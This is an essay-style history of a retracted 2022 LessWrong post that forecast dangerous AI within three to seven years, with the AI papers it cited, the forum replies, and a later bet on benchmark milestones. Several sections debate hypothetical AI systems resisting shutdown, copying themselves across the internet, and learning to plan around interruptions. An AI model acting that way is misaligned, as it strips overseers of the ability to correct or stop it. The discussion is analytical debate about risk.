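# "Not Relevant" and the April 2022 call for a short-timelines fire alarm

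## The AI results of early April 2022 and the forecasts they disturbed

In early April 2022, the pseudonymous author "Not Relevant" published a short post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). It argued, based on a single week of AI papers, that extremely dangerous systems could be three to seven years away. People still cite it because the author withdrew the call for an alarm within days, on 10 April, but stood by the forecast, which other forum users offered to bet against.

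LessWrong is a discussion site for people interested in reasoning well, and the dangers of advanced AI have long been a major topic there. Its readership overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In 2022, EA supplied much of the money for AI safety research. Not Relevant used "EA leadership" as a loose term for the people whose judgement influences where that money goes and which careers people choose as a result. The only one the post names is Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy.

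Not Relevant at first conflated timelines with takeoff, which is easy to do in arguments of this kind. Timelines are a person's estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. "Short" timelines put it within about a decade. Takeoff is how fast AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A person can expect human-level AI in five years and slow improvement after that, or no human-level AI until 2070 and then a runaway jump within weeks, as an AI improves itself and so gets better at improving itself. Forum slang calls such a jump FOOM.

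The original title of the post used the term "fast takeoff". When a commenter asked why the week's papers pointed to a fast takeoff rather than a slow one, Not Relevant conceded the mistake, changed the title and added a footnote. The term remains in the body, where Not Relevant asks readers how likely they think it is that "we are currently within a fast takeoff". The distinction matters for the alarm because better AI systems are fairly direct evidence about when machines will be as good as people, but much weaker evidence about how long anyone will have to react after that.

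### The fire alarm

Regular readers of the forum would have recognized the fire alarm metaphor from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, an early AI safety group.) The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked eight groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five groups neither reacted nor reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Eight groups is a small sample, though Yudkowsky had read replications and variations and thought the effect too large to be a fluke. The standard explanation is pluralistic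 ignorance, in which each person tries not to look panicky while checking how the others react, and so everyone sees only calm faces.

On this account, a fire alarm mainly provides common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, and Yudkowsky could not recall ever having left a building for an alarm and found a real fire.

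Yudkowsky argued that there will never be a fire alarm for AGI. There may be signs that it is close, but people will always be able to dispute them. He based this partly on history. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight would take another half-century, but he and his brother Orville managed it in two years. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and in 1942 he did it himself. If the leading people in a field can misjudge its biggest event by that much, people with average knowledge have little hope of predicting it. Yudkowsky also argued that researchers tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard the work feels with their current tools, even though those tools will change.

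Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists tentatively named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, scores on the schemas jumped unexpectedly, though not to 80%.

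None of this shows that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky granted that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He claimed that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. This created a problem for Not Relevant. If no event will ever serve as the alarm, then waiting for one is a mistake, and someone whom others trust has to sound it deliberately, with only disputable evidence to support it.

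### The smoke: four results

The post links to PaLM, Socratic Models and SayCan, all of which involved Google researchers. Other accounts of that month's news add OpenAI's DALL-E 2. All four are now outdated. In December 2026, the leading models do research mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

PaLM, the plainest of these results, was a very large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced it on 4 April in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. Its design was standard. It had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), against 175 billion for GPT-3, and Google trained it on 6,144 of its own chips. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, children aged nine to twelve average 60%. PaLM solved 58% after seeing eight worked examples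 with the intermediate steps written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The previous best, 55%, had required a version of GPT-3 with extra training on 7,500 such problems, plus a calculator and a separate program to check answers.

A three-point improvement on a maths test is small. Forecasters should have been more interested that PaLM achieved it without the special training, and that it beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English-language tests. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a broader test suite, performance also followed a log-linear trend, meaning that multiplying the model's size by a given factor produced a roughly similar gain each time. Narang and Chowdhery read this as a sign that the benefits of scale had not yet levelled off.

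PaLM was a bigger version of a familiar kind of model. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Wong and colleagues, 2022) instead combined existing models with different strengths by having them exchange text, without training any new ones. The main demonstration was a system that answers questions about first-person video. For each key frame, CLIP, a model that matches images with words, ranks 365 kinds of place and 600 kinds of object by how well they fit the image. GPT-3 takes the top few and generates plausible activities. CLIP then ranks those activities against the image, and GPT-3 turns the top-ranked ones into a sentence for a time-stamped log. To answer "why did I go to the front porch today?", GPT-3 reads the log as if it were a short story and replies that the wearer went to receive a package.

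On a standard test of matching videos to text, the right text ranked first for 42.8% of the videos, competitive with the best earlier systems that had no training on the task. The evidence for the first-person system was weaker, because Zeng and colleagues gave selected examples instead of scores. One log entry has the wearer climbing a staircase and seeing a hamster that was not there, because CLIP misread the frame and GPT-3 repeated the error. People had also scripted the whole exchange between the models in advance.

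SayCan put a language model in charge of a robot. The difficulty, as Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, explained it, is that a language model has no idea what a given robot can do or what is in front of it. Tell it about a spilled drink and it may recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that cannot use one. Their solution was to give the robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", and to score every skill twice. The language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a sensible next step. A second model, which learned from the robot's own successes and failures, estimates how likely the skill is to work from the current position. SayCan multiplies the two:

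$$p(c_i \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \propto p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $s$ is the state of the world and $\ell_\pi$ is the description of a skill. The left side is the chance that the skill makes real progress on the instruction. The terms on the right are the chance that the robot can complete the skill and the chance that the skill is the right one. The robot carries out the top-scoring skill, adds it to the text, and repeats until "done" scores highest. For a spill, this produces a short, feasible plan: find a sponge, pick it up, and bring it over.

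Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen. The system chose a correct plan for 70% of them and carried out 61%. Without the second score, which provided the grounding, the planning rate fell to 38%. Every plan was correct when the instruction spelled out the steps, but the robot succeeded on only a third of long tasks. It usually failed those because the language model stopped too early, after the robot had fetched only one of two objects, for example. Human operators gave 68,000 demonstrations over eleven months to teach the robot its skills. The language model was FLAN, an older Google system, so PaLM and SayCan were still separate results in April 2022.

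DALL-E 2 generated pictures from captions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage process built on CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space. A first model, the prior, takes the caption and produces the numbers for a suitable image. A second, the decoder, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture that fits those numbers. Two further models then enlarge the picture from 64 to 1,024 pixels a side. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, puts the training set at roughly 650 million captioned images.

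DALL-E 2's pictures impressed people more than its measured results did. It scored 10.39 on the usual measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The first DALL-E had scored about 28, but GLIDE, an OpenAI system from the previous year, had already reached 12.24. Human judges found the new pictures more varied than GLIDE's and about equally realistic. Ramesh and colleagues reported that the system mixed up colours when prompted for a red cube on top of a blue cube, and could not reliably spell the words on a sign.

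Even sympathetic observers were unsure whether these results broke the trend. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22*, a blog column on forecasting, doubted that the new systems were bigger game changers than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and counted four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. He seems right about each system on its own. The better case for alarm, which Not Relevant made, was based on combining systems. Socratic Models and SayCan both showed that language models could do new kinds of work once someone connected them to other components.

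### What EA forecasters expected

The forecasts that most influenced EA in early 2022 treated short timelines as possible but not the most likely outcome. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, which requires much more than passing benchmarks. Not Relevant put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within seven years at more than 30%. The two forecasts concern different things, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but anyone who planned around Karnofsky's numbers would have found the post's startling.

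Karnofsky's view drew on a long 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, so the two forecasts were not independent. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and used biological reference points, or "anchors", to estimate it. The lowest anchor was the computation that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the computation in the evolutionary history that produced the brain. Other anchors, in between, started from a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain. Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much money developers would spend, to estimate when someone could afford the training. The median was about 2050, though Cotra brought it forward later in 2022.

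One of the inputs to this estimate had just changed. Chinchilla, a DeepMind result on Alexander's list of the month's milestones, suggested that developers had been training their models inefficiently by making them too large for the amount of text they learned from. Cotra had assumed that the need for data grows more slowly than model size, but DeepMind's figures implied that the two should grow in proportion. The effect on the forecast date was unclear, because developers could now get more from existing budgets, but the largest models would need far more data than Cotra's report had allowed for.

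Surveys of AI researchers were of little use for checking any of this. Yudkowsky had pointed to one in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A different random subset, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave 121 years.

The papers also appeared when the forum's readers were already frightened. At the start of the month Yudkowsky had posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", in which he said that after a career spent trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, he now expected one fairly soon and thought it would probably kill everyone. He proposed to stop counting on success and work for whatever small improvement in the odds was still possible. Some readers were dismayed that the post was so heavily upvoted, and at least one resolved to start working on the problem. A commenter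 under Not Relevant's post had first dismissed Yudkowsky's post as defeatism, but on a second reading took it for a warning against desperate acts such as blowing up a chip factory.

Alexander noticed that the announcement contained nothing new about dates, yet many people who had been moderately worried a few months earlier were now very worried. Alexander admitted to some panic too, and suspected an information cascade, in which members of a small group take their beliefs from one another and from one persuasive person. Many AI forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, were LessWrong readers. So when the site's predicted date for an early form of general AI moved sharply earlier that month, Alexander could not tell how much of the change came from the papers and how much from the mood.

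## The post's argument, the replies and the retraction

*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* makes its forecast in one sentence. Not Relevant thought it more than 30% likely that the world was already in the "crunch-time section of a short-timelines world", with three to seven years left before AI systems reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability". Counting from April 2022, that window runs from April 2025 to April 2029. The systems would get there through Moore's law (the long-running growth in how much computing a given sum buys) and "organizational prioritization" (companies putting more money and people into the work). A footnote adds that human researchers might well get this far without AI that improves itself.

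This is the softened version. Not Relevant edited the post while people were replying, and readers who quoted the post preserved some of the earlier wording.

| Claim | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Where things stand | "quite likely" in a fast takeoff | "very possible (>30%)" in crunch time |
| Time left | 2–5 years | 3–7 years |
| What arrives | AGI | "extremely dangerous levels of capability" |
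| Building an agent that plans | "should not take long" | "altogether possible that it would not take long" |
| The off-switch | nobody can build a goal-directed system that "is fine with you turning it off" | nobody can build one that "isn't going to prevent you from turning it off" |

Most of these edits made the post more cautious, but replacing "AGI" also made the forecast harder to check. AGI at least has definitions, though people disagree about them, whereas the post never specifies what an extremely dangerous system could do.

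Not Relevant also used the 30% figure in three ways. In the body of the post, it is the chance of dangerous capability within the window. In the comments, it is the chance that researchers could combine the week's results into a working agent within about five years. In the post's closing question to readers, it is the threshold for a fast takeoff. A reader could easily give a different answer to each, and some of the disagreement in the thread comes from people answering different questions.

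### From four papers to an agent nobody can stop

Not Relevant first argued that the week's results together supplied most of the parts of an agent that plans in the real world. When a self-described non-expert asked what was so surprising about the results, Not Relevant replied that they covered a large part of what it would take to build something like AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program, for real-world environments. Not Relevant added that combining the parts would "almost certainly not" work immediately, but might work after five years of parallel research without much creative effort.

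Another commenter asked for the details, arguing that if timelines were this short, the whole movement needed to see the evidence. Not Relevant called the matter "a bit of an infohazard" (information that is dangerous to spread) and offered only the hint to imagine EfficientZero with language as its "latent space". EfficientZero learns to play video games by building its own model of how a game works and planning inside that model. The model is normally made of numbers that mean nothing to a person. Not Relevant's version would use language instead, so the agent could describe its situation, predict what each action would lead to, and choose the best one. The April papers would fit this design. PaLM could do the reasoning, Socratic Models showed how to turn images into text, and SayCan turned text into a robot's actions. Not Relevant guessed that the result would be roughly at the level of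 a dog, leaving aside control of a body, and that nobody could predict what it would become with a thousand times more computing.

Not Relevant then argued that nobody knows how to build a system that pursues goals and will not stop people from switching it off, though researchers have tried for decades. Staying on helps with almost any goal, because a system cannot finish the job once it is off. A system with internet access could therefore copy itself to as many places as possible, and, as Not Relevant put it, "There's no off button for the internet." Engineers have always relied on trial and error, for planes and for software, but without an off-switch they could not correct a failed attempt, so they would have to write a perfect reward function (the rule that defines what the system is trying to achieve) on the first try. Not Relevant offered $1,000 to anyone who found a flaw in this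 reasoning that nobody had already refuted.

The argument's first step, the claim about planning agents, is its weakest. One commenter called it "a pretty strong claim" that the rest of the post did not justify. Not Relevant answered "You're completely right" and explained that the post was meant to help people who already agreed find one another and coordinate. That is a reasonable purpose, but it leaves the main technical premise without supporting argument.

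### What the alarm was for

Not Relevant wanted the EA community to switch to advocacy among AI experts that would lead to limits on the use of computing power. The post first said "public advocacy". When a commenter objected that public opinion changes slowly and that decision-makers were a better target, Not Relevant said the phrase should have been "within-expert advocacy" and corrected it. People from EA would work through the experts' professional networks until the message reached all the major labs in the US, the UK and China.

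The comments gave more detail. Cloud companies such as Amazon could refuse to rent out chips until someone had checked the customer's code. Governments could monitor the supply chain to prevent anyone from assembling a data centre's worth of computing. Experts could stigmatise dangerous AI work the way experiments on humans are stigmatised. Not Relevant thought these measures together would "easily" gain a decade.

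The post also claimed that raising the alarm carried no risk of crying wolf, because even if no system had FOOMed within three years, society would have changed so obviously that those who raised it would keep their credibility. When a commenter put the three-to-seven-year scenario at about 10%, Not Relevant replied that even those odds, given the state of safety research, made global coordination necessary as soon as possible.

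### Objections to raising the alarm

One of the first replies came from someone who spent time around "EA leadership" and was also upset by the week's progress. This commenter feared that the community would use up its influence, achieve nothing and lose its ability to think carefully. They pointed out that the post contained no plan, and offered to advocate for a strategy if someone could convince them it would work. Not Relevant replied by private message and then publicly with the retraction. The commenter was right about the missing plan, because limits on computing power are a goal, and the post says little about how a conversation with an AI researcher would lead to a rule binding companies in three countries.

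The post also asked whether Karnofsky was the person to sound the alarm. A commenter quoted an interview in which Karnofsky acknowledged that he had a serious conflict of interest, since his wife, Daniela, was president of the AI company Anthropic and the couple held equity in it.

Another commenter worried that if the alarm worked, governments would rush to look as though they were doing everything possible, and that this would lead to badly targeted bans, stigma, and a transfer of power from researchers to agencies over which EA had no influence. Not Relevant conceded that this was "a real enough risk" and urged anyone planning independent action to coordinate centrally. The commenter gave no examples of earlier alarms that had gone this way, so the prediction was a guess, but the post had no safeguard against that outcome.

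A related worry was that people would hear that AI might soon transform civilization but miss how hard it is to control, which could encourage them to build it faster. Not Relevant thought that "the sharp AI people already know" how transformative AI could be, so publicizing the difficulty of controlling it would do little harm. Victor Novikov disagreed, saying that many people still had a mental block about superhuman AI even though books about it had been out for years.

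Another reader warned that if EA waited too long, the public would start protesting first, and AI researchers would come to associate the whole subject with protesters they did not respect. GeneSmith replied that the survey behind this warning was titled "A majority of the public supports AI development" and found only 10% strongly opposed. This was a fair correction about public opinion at the time, but it did not settle how opinion would develop.

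The sharpest reply addressed the claim about crying wolf. The critic wrote that many innovations affect society, and that predicting such an effect is very different from putting a 30% chance on catastrophe. Since the post named no event that could show it to be wrong, the critic argued, its author would have "baseball fields worth of wiggle room" and could claim to have been basically correct whatever happened. The critic added that in most possible futures nothing terrible would happen soon, and EA would have wasted money and reputation. The critic put the chance that the world was in a fast takeoff at under 1%, but admitted that this number was also meaningless without an event to score it against.

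Not Relevant accepted the criticism about vagueness but rejected the critic's probability of 1%. This seems the right response. The critic gave that figure in answer to the question about takeoff, so it did not contradict a 30% chance of dangerous capability by 2029, but the forecast did need a test. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022) tried to supply one by offering a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. In the discussion of that offer, someone who appears to be Not Relevant said of the crying-wolf passage, "I regret that statement".

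### Was 30% too high?

Aidan O'Gara made the most detailed case against the forecast itself, and strongly disagreed that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten years. PaLM pointed to faster progress in language, O'Gara wrote, but that success might not carry over to the many other fields that have little data to learn from. Karnofsky's timelines seemed reasonable to O'Gara and, if anything, slightly short. The 2015 survey of researchers that Yudkowsky had cited gave only a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2024.

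O'Gara also linked to *Concerns with BioAnchors Timelines*, which argues against putting much weight on the brain comparisons in Cotra's report. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had estimated that a brain performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. A $10,000 Nvidia chip could perform $10^{14}$. DeepMind had used about $10^{23}$ operations to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the game StarCraft, which is about as many as a brain running at $10^{15}$ per second would perform in four years. Cotra's lowest anchor, the human lifetime, therefore implied a 22% chance that existing computers were enough to train transformative AI. Since no such AI had appeared, O'Gara put less trust in the brain-based anchors and more in the evolutionary one, which gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2090.

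This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose that someone is 50% confident in the lifetime anchor, and that the rival view was certain nothing transformative would have appeared yet. The anchor itself gave a 78% chance of the same outcome. By Bayes' rule, the person's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.78}{0.5 \times 0.78 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

A drop from 50% to 44% does not justify moving the expected date by decades. Cotra had also spent less time on the evolutionary anchor than on any other. It assumed that all our ancestors had brains the size of a nematode worm's, and O'Gara acknowledged that its assumptions were extremely rough.

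Evan Murphy, another commenter, responded that prominent people outside EA, such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, had also warned about advanced AI. O'Gara replied that warning about AI doesn't mean expecting it soon. The 2015 open letter that Murphy cited contained no timelines, and Gates expected progress to take at least five times as long as the futurist Ray Kurzweil did. Murphy accepted the point about Gates. FeepingCreature objected that the researchers' survey predated even the first GPT model, so a new one would surely show earlier dates. When a new survey came out later in 2022, O'Gara reported that the median had moved only from 2061 to 2059. O'Gara thought the researchers were wrong, but the result confirmed that Not Relevant was far from the typical view in the field.

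Forecasters on Metaculus were much closer to Not Relevant's view. Xodarap first cited the site as evidence that the week's papers had changed little. Sam Bowman, an AI professor who worked on language models, suggested that people who followed the field had already taken such progress into account. Bowman noted that the site's forecasters gave more than a 10% chance before spring 2025, which was slightly more aggressive than Bowman's own view. Xodarap looked again and found a 25% chance before April 2029, the end of Not Relevant's window. The question used a fairly weak definition of general AI, and forecasts on the same site for a stricter definition were about a decade later. Even so, Not Relevant's 30% looks bold but hardly eccentric beside these forecasts. O'Gara had shown that most experts expected slower progress, but had given much less reason to think that they were right.

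### Systems that do not mind the off-switch

Several readers disputed the argument about control. One noted that no AI system had yet shown the problem. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, in some sense has the goal of winning, but it does nothing to stop anyone from turning it off. The idea of resisting shutdown barely makes sense for a language model, since separate runs of the model share no memory.

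Gwern, another commenter, explained why AlphaZero might be a special case. Its programmers gave it a perfect simulator of the game, and it plans entirely inside that simulator, where it is never interrupted. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its model of the world from experience. If that experience includes interruptions, the program could learn that they happen and plan around them. Deleting the interrupted games might not help, because the program could then become unsure about the missing situations and avoid them. Gwern's argument was theoretical, and O'Gara remarked elsewhere in the thread that most work on the subject was too.

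Wei Dai proposed working with language models instead. If they were going to form the core of future AI, developers could train them on statements saying, for example, that the system should turn off when authorized humans want it to. Dai called this very risky but put the chance of getting "lucky" at perhaps 20%. A critic replied that a model can learn to write "should" without the word affecting what it does, and might repeat that it ought to turn off "as it kills us". O'Gara sided with Dai, arguing that existing language models only predict text and so are not agents with anything to protect.

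Not Relevant replied, "It's not the worst idea in the world!" The worry was that someone would retrain the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it reward, and that its words would then no longer reflect its actions. Not Relevant thought careful developers might be able to control a system at roughly human level, but one careless developer could still ruin everything, so coordination remained urgent.

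The objection therefore partly succeeded. It showed that the post was too sweeping about trial and error, though not that a capable agent would accept being turned off. People could experiment freely on the systems of 2022 and on any later ones that lacked the ability or inclination to resist. The post's argument applies only once systems could and would resist, and the post gives no way to tell when that would be.

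### Would governments keep to a limit?

The request depended on limits that rival governments would respect. One commenter thought it was far too late for this kind of regulation because the world lacked the institutions for it. Not Relevant replied that the institutions existed and only persuasion was missing, and that if the Chinese and US governments took the danger seriously, almost nobody else could get enough chips. Another reader thought this was too optimistic, since it required two superpowers to give up a potentially unlimited advantage over each other. States had partly managed to control nuclear weapons, but this had taken many years, a huge inspection system, and physical materials that inspectors could count.

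Jeff Rose argued that AI controls that worked only as well as nuclear non-proliferation would fail. Nine countries had nuclear weapons, including at least four that non-proliferation efforts had failed to stop. The equivalent for AI would be four groups deploying AGI, and deployment itself is the danger. Not Relevant answered that only one of the nine had ever used its weapons, and that the incentives for AI should be better. Although a country may gain an advantage by breaking a nuclear agreement, Not Relevant argued, one that builds an uncontrollable AI dies along with everyone else, so its leaders have no reason to cheat once they understand this.

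The reply to this, the most damaging in the exchange, was that countries would race to build systems slightly less powerful than an uncontrollable AI. Those systems would have large scientific and military benefits, and each country would fear that the other was ahead. Not Relevant agreed that nobody would give them up. Jalex Stark then asked how anyone would tell which side of the line a new system was on. Not Relevant drew the line at the "unbounded utility maximizer", a system that pursues its goal without limit, and claimed that governments that understood the problem could work out for themselves where that line lay, because the problem was "a mathematical truth".

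Stark had the stronger argument. The incentives change only if every government knows in advance which system will kill it, and Not Relevant wrote in the post that nobody understands these systems well enough to control them. Not Relevant also conceded that the comparison would get weaker as researchers got closer to solving the control problem, since a government that thinks it can probably control its AI has good reason to go ahead. Limits on computing power could still be useful, because they could slow everyone down without anyone having to identify the fatal system. But given these incentives, persuading experts of the danger would not have been enough to make those limits hold.

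### The retraction of 10 April

On 10 April, Not Relevant added a note to the top of the post, left the text below "as a record", and told many of the critics individually. In the note, Not Relevant called the post "rash and ill-conceived", said that it lacked clear goals and failed to meet its vague ones, and apologized. Not Relevant also invited readers to trust the author's opinions less in future, and wrote that, in retrospect, the post had been an attempt to express exasperation at the news.

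Not Relevant withdrew the call for an alarm as unlikely to produce the "calculated concerted effort" that coordination needed. Not Relevant still stood by "my claims on roughly-human AGI probability" and still thought that the week's news had shortened timelines. The post had worded the forecast slightly differently, as being about "extremely dangerous levels of capability". Not Relevant was now unsure whether AGI built in this way could improve itself quickly (FOOM), and described such a jump as the main reason for an alarm.

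That doubt had developed in the comments. A reader had argued that the new models got their intelligence from human text and so seemed unlikely to gain skills that humans lacked. Not Relevant agreed that the papers were better evidence for AGI than for FOOM, and added that if human-level AI turned out to be this straightforward, that might even count against superintelligence following soon after. But in the same comment, Not Relevant warned that large clusters of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could do "civilization-ending damage" without any rapid takeoff. By that reasoning, and by the post's own footnote, the danger remained even without FOOM. The retraction is more convincing as an admission that the alarm had no plan behind it than as an argument that there was nothing to raise an alarm about. One reader took it this way and encouraged Not Relevant to keep working,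 with others, on who should sound an alarm and whether it should have several levels.

*When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted the apology and a version of the post that still linked to DALL-E 2. It joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could be "shamed for not being Bayesian enough". (A good Bayesian changes a belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants.) The joke is slightly inaccurate, because Not Relevant gave up the plan but didn't change the probability.

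The blog post then compared the timing of a response to AI with the timing of a response to a pandemic. A pandemic is easiest to stop early, but that is also when it is hardest to persuade anyone to lock down a city, because car accidents are still killing more people each day than the virus. An AI that escaped onto the internet could spread in a similar way after a period in which everything seemed under control. Marginal Revolution asked which signals people should watch for but suggested none. Not Relevant's critics had explained why a week of papers was not a good enough signal, but hardly any of them had named one that would be.

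## The bet against the forecast and the shift in timelines, 2022 to 2023

On 9 April 2022, the day before the retraction, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones they had listed. They thought the 30% forecast "strongly overstated" and worried that it would push EA's leaders to act hastily. A taker could choose between a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds and one of 1 January 2030 at 3:1 odds in the pair's favour.

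| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | More than 80% in every subject |
| Size of a single training run | More than $10^{30}$ operations, or $1 billion at cloud-computing prices (self-driving excluded) |
| MATH, a set of high-school competition problems | More than 90%, with no calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt at each |
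| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | A gold medal |
| A robot that washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and fills a cabinet | An error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of the time a person takes |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The robot milestone resembled a feat that a panellist had tentatively named to Yudkowsky years earlier. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose the bet if any two milestones were met, so they could be right about robots and cars and still have to pay. Readers disagreed widely about when the milestones would be met. One, who worked on robots, expected the robot milestone and all four tests of knowledge, maths and programming to remain unmet in 2030, while another expected all seven to be met by 2024.

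### What the odds implied

At even odds, a taker gains on average if the chance of two or more milestones is above 50%. The 2030 version was more demanding, because the taker risked $1,500 to win $500. If $p$ is the chance of two or more milestones by the deadline, the taker gains on average only when

$$500p - 1500(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.75$$

One critic objected that this did not contradict the post. Not Relevant had put the chance of dangerous AI at about 30%, which was no obvious reason to be 75% confident of anything on the list. The critic roughly agreed with the post and would also have turned down the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. He added that the even-odds bet for 2026 directly challenged Not Relevant's claim that big changes would be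 obvious within three years.

Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that dangerous AI would certainly bring at least two of the milestones with it, and let $q$ be the chance of two milestones in a world where AI stays safe. Then

$$p = 0.3 + 0.7q$$

This exceeds 0.75 only if $q$ is above about 0.64. For the 2026 bet, $q$ would have to be above about 0.29, even if we generously assume that every future with dangerous AI by 2029 would have produced two milestones by the start of 2026. So the critic was right that someone who thought the benchmarks were hard could consistently hold the 30% forecast and refuse both bets. Losing the bet would not have shown that the forecast was right either. For someone at the break-even point for 2030, seeing two milestones met should raise the chance of dangerous AI from 30% to 0.3/0.75, or 40%.

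Several readers concluded from the odds that Barnett and Besiroglu must have short timelines themselves. Barnett did expect to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at 3:1 he needed only slightly more than a one-in-four chance of winning to expect a profit. He denied that this made his timelines short. AI had been beating benchmarks since 2012, he wrote, and each time researchers had replaced the beaten benchmark with a harder one. He saw a "huge gap" between high scores and a large effect on the economy. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because people who expected a fast takeoff and people who expected a slow one could agree that high scores would come before AGI.

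Barnett also said he would be baffled if AGI could be imminent while there were still no good self-driving cars, no dish-washing robots and no AI that did well on maths word problems. Not Relevant disagreed about the cars and robots, because driving and handling objects require excellent models of what is happening on video and solutions to control problems that have little to do with abstract reasoning. The danger Not Relevant had in mind could come from a system that was extremely good at software engineering but understood the physical world not much better than the systems of 2022. Of the seven milestones, Not Relevant thought only MMLU and APPS were likely to be met in such a world, though the two maths tests were also plausible.

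Other critics objected because the offer gave no reasons for expecting slow progress, and one complained that people were upvoting it as if it were an argument against the alarm. Barnett answered that requiring an essay with a bet would discourage people from betting, but he changed the title so that it no longer addressed what EA's leaders should do. Another reader pointed out that bets pay out only at the end, in credibility as well as in money, whereas an alarm has to come early enough for people to act. Even a perfectly designed bet therefore could not have settled in April 2022 whether EA's leaders should listen.

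### Winnings that may be worthless

The bet also had a practical problem, because nobody could collect if AI killed everyone, and $500 would hardly matter if AI made everyone rich. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors who expect AGI soon likewise gain little by betting on it, because the bet ties up their money until the money loses its value. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices reflect what traders know.) One commenter under the offer complained that the 2030 version would lock up a taker's money for eight years for a return of 33%. A taker who won would earn about 3.7% a year.

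The usual solution is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky at the start of their bet, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a later, larger bet of the same kind. Its author gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027.

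Barnett and Besiroglu's bet suffered less from this problem than a bet on doom would have, because AI could reach the milestones years before any catastrophe. Nathan Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 version, said he was betting on "frightening progress" towards a runaway takeoff and did not expect the takeoff itself to happen by the deadline. He mainly wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously, and was not worried about the details of payment.

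### The takers and the concessions

Only two people formally took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Not Relevant also accepted the 2026 version, in the same comment where they expressed regret for the post, but is not on Barnett's list of takers. Someone later wondered whether the small number of takers showed a gap between what people on the forum believed and what they said. That is possible, but the odds and the eight-year wait were ordinary reasons for people with short timelines to decline, and Barnett suspected that few of them had noticed how easy some of the benchmarks were.

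In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model for mathematics that scored just over 50% on MATH, where the previous best had been 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many only required plugging numbers into a formula. The old record also came from GPT-2, a small, outdated model, so it was a poor guide to what larger models could do. He concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought. He put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the break-even points for his side. But he moved his median date for AGI up by only a few years.

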